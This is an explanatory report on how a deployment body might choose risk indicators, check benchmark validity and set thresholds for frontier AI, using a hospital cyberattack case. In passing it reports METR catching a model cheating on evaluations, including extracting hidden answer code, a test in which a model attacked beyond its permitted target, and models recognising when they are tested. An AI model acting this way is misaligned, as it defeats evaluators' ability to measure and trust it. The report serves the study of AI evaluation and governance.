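For frontier AI, the usual conflict is between measuring harm directly and choosing an indicator that is practical to measure. Nobody can count hospital closures caused by a model that is not yet on sale, so the body has to use proxies, and people misjudge these in a predictable way. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, asked people to weigh the cost of pollution controls once against illness and once against emissions, a proxy for illness. Almost all of them gave emissions more weight than their own views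 on illness justified, and the error was large enough to lead to much worse choices in a simulated policy decision. They seemed to rely on a general feeling that pollution matters, without working out how much illness a given cut in emissions would prevent. The experiment did not involve AI, but a body that sees a model's hacking score rise by 12 points could easily make the same mistake. To guard against it, members can write next to each proxy how much real harm they think a given change implies.

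The last step is to compare the options on each indicator in a consequence table. The table below continues the hospital case with invented figures for the first year, each relative to holding the model back.

| End | Indicator | Broad release | Staged release | Vetted users only | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals stay open | Days of closure from attacks that use the model | 0–400 | 0–150 | 0–60 | 0 |
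| Defenders get ahead of attackers | Serious flaws fixed before anyone exploits them | 300 | 300 | 280 | 0 |
| Maintainers keep their evenings | Extra unpaid hours per maintainer per month | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Patients get answers | People with a diagnosis they would otherwise lack | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The developer earns money | Revenue, in millions of dollars | 900 | 700 | 200 | 0 |

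The members can fill in the top row without agreeing on a forecast, because each range runs from the developer's estimate to the hospital's. They can also see what they would give up by choosing one option over another, which an overall safety score would not show. If they choose staged over broad release, they lose 1,500 diagnoses and $200 million in revenue, but avoid up to 250 days of closure and save each maintainer 15 hours a month.

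*Consequence Tables*, a guide from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, cautions that people using a table can still decide badly unless they can reduce the problem to two or three objectives and two or three options. Members can drop any option that is worse than another on at least one row and better on none. They can also set aside a row that barely differs between the remaining options, as the flaws row would if they ruled out holding the model back. The group later has to set criterion weights, which determine how much each remaining row counts. Environmental planners have used such tables for decades, but no developer or regulator appears to have published one for a frontier release.

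### What a body could measure

Candidates for frontier AI fall into five kinds, shown here with examples from the hospital case.

| Kind | Example | Available before release? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of copied hospital networks the model breaks into | Yes | Criminals may never use the ability |
| Behaviour | Share of test runs in which the model attacks a target outside its instructions | Yes | The model may behave differently in real use |
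| Safeguard strength | Share of skilled testers who get attack code despite the safeguards | Yes | Criminals may be more patient than testers |
| Incidents | Confirmed attacks in which criminals used the model | Only from limited use or earlier models | Victims may not know or may not report it |
| Harm to outsiders | Days of hospital closure, maintainers' unpaid hours | Only from limited use or earlier models | Investigators struggle to trace it to one model |

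Most indicators available before a release are proxies, and the direct ones become available only afterwards. A developer can run capability tests itself, but hospitals and maintainers hold most of the records on closures and workload. If affected groups have no part in choosing indicators, the set will probably favour what the developer can measure, even if nobody intends that.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, proposes connecting these kinds of indicator with an if-then rule. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a matching value, or development stops until it does. The paper gives an example, labelled as fictional,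 that uses a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect it to a specified security level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

The rule links the risk indicator, the control indicator and the amount of risk the body accepts, so any two of them determine the third. In a simplified example with invented numbers, let *N* be the number of serious attempts a year to use the model against hospitals, *b* the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, however often they try, and *s* the share of networks they then break into because of the model's help. The expected number of extra break-ins a year is *N* × *b* × *s*. Suppose *N* is 50 and the body accepts at most one extra break-in a year. If the model breaks into 6 of the 20 copied networks, and the copies are realistic, *s* is 30%, so *b* must not exceed 1/(50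 × 0.3), or about 6.7%. If it breaks into 10 of the 20, the limit on *b* falls to 4%.

If criminals make twice as many attempts, each limit halves even though the model has not changed. Campos and colleagues therefore also want external risk indicators, such as growth in criminals' use of AI. They distinguish three kinds of control indicator: containment, which covers theft of the model; deployment, which covers misuse by people with access; and assurance, which covers positive evidence that a dangerously capable model will not cause harm. In early 2025 they knew of no method that gave strong assurance.

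The weak point is *s*, because a test score alone doesn't give the chance of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in rounds. The experts might say which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Campos and colleagues admit that such links are still hard to establish. Pairing risk indicators with control indicators has at least become a standard for reviewing developers' plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses whether companies use both to express the risk they accept.

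A single model's indicators also can't measure the risk from several models used together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, pointed out that several models could together exceed the limit even if each is below it alone. For example, an attacker might plan with one company's model and write the code with another's.

### One set of indicators for cyber misuse

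A body worried about attacks on hospitals might start with the seven indicators below. The preferences are plausible guesses based on each party's position, since no such negotiation has taken place.

| Draft indicator | Who would add it | Who would strike it out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public hacking benchmark | Developer | Regulator: the model may have seen the tasks in training |
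| Share of 20 copied hospital networks broken into, with safeguards off | Regulator, hospitals | Developer: customers never get the model in that form |
| Share of skilled testers who get working attack code within 40 hours, with safeguards on | Regulator, developer | Hospitals: thieves who steal the model face no safeguards |
| Share of legitimate security requests the model refuses | Developer, hospital defenders | Regulator: it creates pressure to weaken safeguards |
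| Attacks in which investigators find that criminals used the model | Regulator, hospitals | Developer: a rival's model might have served them as well |
| Days of hospital closure after cyberattacks | Hospitals | Developer: hospitals also closed before AI |
| Unpaid hours maintainers spend on reports of flaws | Maintainers | Developer: finding flaws is a benefit |

Every objection serves the party that makes it, but most are partly right, and the five tests help to sort them. Days of closure are a direct but ambiguous measure of the model's effect, because criminals attacked hospitals long before they had these tools. The body could count only closures in which investigators found evidence of AI use, and accept that it will miss some. The developer's complaint about rivals' models is a reason to keep counting attacks and to add an external indicator, such as how well the best freely downloadable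 model does on the same 20 networks. Maintainers' hours and fixed flaws should both stay, because finding a flaw helps hospitals but also makes work for maintainers.

The two network tests belong together. The test with the safeguards off measures what a thief would get and serves as the risk indicator, while the testers' success rate with the safeguards on is the control indicator. The hospitals' objection about theft calls for a separate containment indicator, such as an outside team's rating of how well the developer protects the model's files.

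The regulator is right to be wary of the public benchmark. Another problem with such tests is that models can reach the maximum score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, against 30.3%. The programmer Simon Willison notes that these are the company's own figures. A model better than Astra could not score higher on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer serve as a risk indicator for newer models. ExploitGym still has room for higher scores, so a body could keep it as an easy way to compare models. It could then base the decision on tests in the copied networks, whose contents it can keep private and change.

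### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test has validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Kasirzadeh distinguishes validity from reliability, which means that different evaluators get consistent results. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten laboratories could get the same hacking score for a model without learning anything about the risk it poses to hospitals.

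Many published benchmarks come without evidence that they measure what they claim to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of targets like "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53.4% gave evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Developers' private tests may be better, but outsiders have little way to check.

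The review gives an example of how a sensible-looking test can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Copied hospital networks could have the same defect if engineers built them from modern, well-documented software, since real hospitals also run old scanners that staff are afraid to update.

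A body can check the validity of its tests by comparing them with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard criteria from psychology. The first, *convergent validity*, is that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together. If three hacking tests rank ten models in three different orders, at least two of them are measuring something else. The second, *discriminant validity*, is that the scores should separate that ability from others. If all three tests rank the models exactly as a general knowledge quiz does, they may be measuring general knowledge instead of hacking ability.

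The second problem has already occurred in AI safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety. The correlation is a bigger problem for a control indicator, which should show whether the safeguards improved, than for a risk indicator, since a more capable model may well be more dangerous. The paper also warns that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, because a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

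Agreement between tests does not show that they predict harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that benchmark scores depend on chains of proxies whose validity researchers assume without justification. In the hospital case, the chain runs from copied networks to real networks, from what the model can do to what criminals attempt, and from a break-in to a closed ward. Members could write down the evidence for each link. Security staff can judge the first link by comparing the copied networks with the real ones. The second would need incident records for several models, and until those exist the body should label it an assumption.

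### How much does the result depend on the tester?

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same set-up. It counted as cheating any attempt that exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

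| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it was not a neutral choice, and it left a very wide interval. With a threshold of 40 hours, the model would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two.

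The right method depends on the harm in question. A company that wants to delegate programming work and have it done honestly should count cheating as failure. A hospital that worries about break-ins has less reason to do so, because a model that finds an unexpected way round a barrier is showing part of the ability the hospital fears. The body could report both figures and treat the cheating rate as a separate indicator of behaviour. METR judged overall that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

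Test results also vary with the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions, offers an unusually clean comparison, although it isn't a safety test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness, well above its best result with the standard one.

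OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after the company turned on two memory settings that it uses in its own products. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it makes a good argument that tests should resemble real use. The press then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, although the two came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake in its own coverage.

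ARC Prize now publishes both results because the standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. The second result matters more for a risk indicator. Campos and colleagues recommend that testers try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as an attacker would. The definition of an indicator should therefore specify the model version, the harness, the memory settings, the spending limit and whether the safeguards are on. Without those details, "breaks into 6 of 20 networks" is ambiguous in the sense that Keeney and Gregory warned about.

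### Are the test items sound?

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Experts had screened the problems for faults, but OpenAI later audited 138 that one of its models had not consistently solved. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these had serious faults. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a function, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

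The percentage applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI picked out, but these faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been due to faults in the test.

There was also an error in the other direction. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems, which it must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

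OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the test's 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The company withdrew its recommendation. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 were sound, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. This may be partly because some tasks had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes.

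OpenAI says that such results inform its safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A deployment body should therefore audit a sample of a test's items before adopting it, including tasks that models pass as well as ones they fail. Auditing only the failures will find faults that understate a model's performance but miss those that overstate it. The more dangerous fault in a risk indicator is wrongly rejecting successful attacks, while in a control indicator it is wrongly recording that a safeguard held.

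### How many runs are enough?

When OpenAI launched Astra, it described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The difference is large, but how much Astra's 0% result proves depends on the number of runs.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

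| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million |

Three hundred test runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. If people use the model for a million comparable tasks a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 failures a day. For rare and severe harms, no realistic number of test runs will be enough, so the body will also need evidence of other protections, such as limits on access or monitoring that catches a failure before it does damage.

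The rule also determines how much testing the control indicator from the hospital case requires. At 10 networks out of 20, the safeguards could let through no more than 4% of attackers. To show this, the body would need about 75 independent attempts by skilled testers, all of them unsuccessful. At 40 hours each, that is 3,000 hours of expert work. If one tester succeeded, the body would need even more attempts.

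Small samples also make the risk indicator imprecise. If a model breaks into 6 of 20 copied networks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 54%. The body therefore could not confidently tell a model at the trigger of 6 from one at the threshold of 10, so it should build more copies or lower the trigger.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs of the same ten tasks provide much less information than runs of 300 different tasks. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model does, a clean record may show little about how it behaves outside tests.

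### The choices behind a safety claim

The decision about when to stop testing can bias the result even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a developer tests a model, adjusts it after a failure, tests it again and stops at the first pass. If the adjustments achieve nothing and the model has a 30% chance of passing each round by luck, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. A report of only the last round would show a pass and omit any earlier failures. Developers can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and the stopping rule beforehand and publishing the results of every round.

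Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that many such decisions are value judgements that developers present as technical method. Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document that reports its safety tests. Astra sometimes refused tasks in a test of its dangerous abilities, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A hypothetical model that solves 8 of 20 tasks, fails 6 and refuses 6 would score 70% by this method and 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, since it risks overstating a danger, and the company disclosed it. But no rule required OpenAI to identify it as a choice about which error is worse.

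She also cites the card's report that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. The company released the model anyway, and its main safeguard was the model's underlying alignment, roughly its disposition to act as its makers intend. Better tests could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but people would still have to judge how much was acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers must make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would place each of their decisions on the list and state the principle behind it. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare them across companies and ask why a developer consistently differed from the others. She wants the next revision of the EU's Code of Practice to include the list.

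Nobody has tried this yet. A developer could fill in every entry with the same bland justification, and the Office would gain the power to decide which choices appear on the list. Some details would also stay confidential for good reasons. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A public entry on stopping rules would still let the hospital representative see that the developer had stopped after 75 attempts on the safeguards and ask why it had not made 300.

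## Setting thresholds: how much risk is acceptable

A body that has agreed to count break-ins still has to decide how many are too many. It can set a *risk threshold*, which limits the harm itself, taking into account both its likelihood and its severity, such as "no more than one extra hospital break-in a year." Or it can set a *capability threshold*, which limits what the model can do, such as breaking into 10 of the 20 copied hospital networks. Testers can only measure the capability, even though members care about the harm.

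*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. This is calculated like expected utility, with harms in place of values. By this definition, a model's risk depends on how it is deployed. If a developer opened a model to everyone after a trial with 500 vetted users, the risk would rise even though the model's test scores stayed the same.

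### Using one threshold to set the other

Companies that publish limits mostly use capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies derive these from risk thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI system's abilities to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit. The company would then rely mainly on that level as its capability threshold.

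In the hospital case, the risk model is the break-in formula, *N* × *b* × *s*. If the body accepts one extra break-in a year, expects 50 attempts and believes the safeguards let through 4% of attackers, the threshold is 10 of the 20 networks. A member who thinks 10 is too lenient can then say whether she disputes the acceptable number of break-ins, the expected number of attempts or the strength of the safeguards.

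Without a risk threshold, a company may accept far more risk from one capability than another, because it never measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for instance when criminals cannot access the model.

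The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A threshold fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy could be to have separate assessors each judge one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, which makes it harder for any of them to steer the total.

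Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them until risk estimates improve. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that the company's own risk estimate shows to be too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings large benefits. That leaves a lot to the company's judgement, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

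### What nuclear power, aviation and chemicals can lend

Regulators in other industries have published numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples.

| Field | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public, per plant per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| US aviation | Failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, per flight-hour | 1 in a billion | – |
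| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people, per year | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

**Frequency-severity curves.** The last two rows are points on curves that regulators draw with the number of deaths, *N*, on one axis and the yearly frequency of such accidents, *F*, on the other. A simple limit has the form *F* = *k*/*N*ᵃ. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if *a* is 1 and a hundred times rarer if *a* is 2. The higher value expresses a special aversion to disasters. The format suits frontier AI, whose harms run from one closed ward to thousands of deaths, and to use it, members must state how much worse they consider a single large disaster than many small accidents. The numbers are much harder to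 adopt, because the British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000 and a body would have almost no accident records with which to check where a model lies on the curve.

**Limits for individuals.** Many regulators limit any one person's chance of death to one in a million per year, and most seem to have copied their limits from each other. That may be strict enough for people living near a power station, but applied to all 8 billion people whom a widely used model might affect, it would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year. American nuclear regulators apply their individual limit to people within 1 mile of a plant and their societal limit to people within 50 miles, but a cyberattack can reach any connected hospital in the world.

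**Aviation.** Under the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, a developer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Aircraft engineers calculate such rates from the known failure rates of parts and their backups. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, and they poorly understand why their models fail. Aviation's division of roles does transfer to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the US aviation regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

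A body that set a separate limit for each of ten AI harms and never added them up could accept ten times the risk it intended. The American regulator for rocket launches used to set separate limits, allowing a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't say how to combine them.

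British safety law uses two limits to keep risk **as low as reasonably practicable**. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The principle goes back to a 1974 Act. Critics say it is vague, makes people too cautious and holds back innovation. Its structure transfers quite well to frontier AI, because a body can require affordable safeguards without first agreeing on a precise probability.

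*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends the principle for frontier AI because even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite. But if the loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to avoiding it, and the developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever. So the body would still have to put a finite figure on the loss or set a separate limit on its probability.

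### The limits that companies and legislators have chosen

| Threshold | Where the line falls | Who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open new routes to severe harm | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic |
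| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Anthropic |
| EU Code of Practice, risk tiers | Each developer defines its own tiers and adds a safety margin | Developers, under rules that independent chairs drafted |
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage | State legislature |
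| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Anthropic, for Congress to adopt |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that closed hospitals and caused $5 billion in damage would be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

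Under CB-2, as described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the experts it would otherwise have to recruit might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that the earlier wording referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", so the change in May might have made the threshold harder to reach, though Anthropic presents it as a clarification.

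Anthropic bases both thresholds on its own analysis of how an attack might happen. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff have to argue the case each time. A model can cross a threshold without the company considering the risk high. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of one of its system cards, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, applied its safeguards, and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". A developer could read that phrase as one in 100,000 and a hospital as one in 100.

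*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar vagueness in one developer's framework, which scored 3% for defining its risk tolerance because it promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without specifying that level. Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta uses them to decide when to stop, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide when to strengthen safeguards.

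Signatories to the EU Code must leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and people getting round safeguards. For example, if testers think better tools would let the model break into three more networks, the body should lower a threshold of 10 to 7. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. The Code also lists acceptable ways to present a risk estimate. Its numerical sample is "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage", and the developer fills in the numbers.

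SB 53 uses specific figures to determine which risks a developer must assess, but the statute doesn't explain how they were derived. Anthropic's draft bill would use the same figures to limit when the government could block a model's release or use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of October 2026, the risk would have to exceed those figures and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the law would override some state laws, including California's.

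The bill's severity figures are low enough to include many accidents, so much would depend on the word "imminent". A 30% chance of a $2 billion attack eight months from now is foreseeable, but a judge might not call it imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic drafted the bill and would be subject to it, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the power to stop models narrow. The figures may still be right, but a body should not adopt them merely because they appear in two texts, since one may have copied the other.

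### The break-even rule

The company thresholds describe abilities and the legal ones describe damage, but none of them states a probability. A simple calculation can supply one. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* whatever happens and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The safeguard is worth having when *p* × *L* > *C*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives

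*p* > *C*/*L*.

The members don't have to agree on *p*. Each one only has to decide whether her own estimate is above or below *C*/*L*.

Suppose six weeks of restricted access with outside monitoring would cost $50 million. The developer puts the chance of the disaster at 0.1%, and the regulator puts it at 0.3%.

| | If the loss is $10 billion | If the loss is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability, *C*/*L* | 0.5% | 0.05% |
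| Expected loss on the developer's estimate | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss on the regulator's estimate | $30 million | $300 million |
| Is the safeguard worth $50 million? | No, on both estimates | Yes, on both estimates |

The two estimates differ by a factor of three but lead to the same answer in each column. If the regulator wants the safeguard and the developer doesn't, the regulator is probably assuming a $100 billion disaster and the developer a $10 billion one, so their dispute is about *L*. Estimating how many hospitals an attack might close, and for how long, would be a better use of their time than another study of the odds.

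The safeguard breaks even at a loss (*L*) of $50 billion on the developer's probability estimate and about $16.7 billion on the regulator's. If both believe that the loss lies between those figures, whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on whose estimate is right, and more research on the probability is worth paying for. The body should therefore settle the likely range of *L* before it commissions that research.

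A safeguard that prevents only half of such disasters is worth half as much, so the break-even probability doubles. The British principle lowers it. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must act whenever *p* > *C*/(3*L*), which is about 0.17% for a $10 billion loss. The regulator's 0.3% is above that threshold and the developer's 0.1% is below it, so under this standard their dispute about probability would again affect the decision. No developer or regulator appears to have published either calculation for a frontier release.

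### Losses that the rule handles badly

**Losses that fall on others.** A developer that applies the rule to its own accounts will count only the part of the loss it would bear. If lawsuits and lost customers came to 5% of a $10 billion loss, its break-even probability would be 10% instead of 0.5%. The body should count the whole loss, but the total doesn't show who bears it. A loss that insurers spread over millions of policies counts the same as one of the same size that closes every hospital in a poor region. The developer also supplies most of the figures for *C*, and doubling the claimed cost of a delay doubles the break-even probability.

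**Irreversible harm.** The rule assumes the decision is made now, with present knowledge. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case *p* is 3%, and otherwise *p* is zero. The overall probability is 0.3%, so with a $10 billion loss the expected loss is $30 million, less than the $50 million cost of the safeguard. Now suppose that a test costing $5 million, including the delay, would show whether the model is dangerous. The developer could test first and buy the safeguard only if it is. The expected cost is $5 million + 0.1 × $50 million = $10 million, which is lower than that of either releasing without the safeguard or buying it immediately. But the test comes too late if the developer has already published the model's files for anyone to download. A body should therefore demand more before an irreversible step than the simple rule implies.

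**Harms without a price.** Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it works badly for harms that people can't express in money, such as discrimination. Deaths are a middle case, because governments put a monetary value on saving a life but many people reject the practice. If the members treat human extinction as an infinite loss, *C*/*L* is zero and every safeguard passes, including never releasing the model, so the rule no longer helps them choose. They could leave such harms out of the calculation and limit their probability separately, much as British nuclear regulators limit the risk of death regardless of the electricity's value.

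### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

It seems fair to judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the increase over some baseline, because criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline from past attack rates, incident reports and expert review. It notes that this works differently for loss of control over an AI system, which has no baseline without AI.

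Using a rival's model as the baseline for risk is contentious. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did so explicitly or by implication, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The case for it is serious, because if criminals can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards, stricter safeguards on a new one may lose its developer customers without protecting anyone. The same reasoning applies to models the public can download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a model adds little risk if it merely repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, although most evaluations don't compare models with those alternatives, and modifying a model later can weaken its protections.

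Anthropic gave a related reason in February 2026 for dropping its commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not yet happened. When its case for going ahead depends partly on a comparison with competitors and the industry's total risk is high, it must publish an analysis of those competitors and of its own efforts to seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

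Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison accurately, since they struggle to measure even their own models and rivals keep some safeguards confidential. Even an accurate comparison shows that total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Accidents are different because, for example, a second company that weakens its protections against dangerous medical advice exposes its own users to new risk, whatever the first company did.

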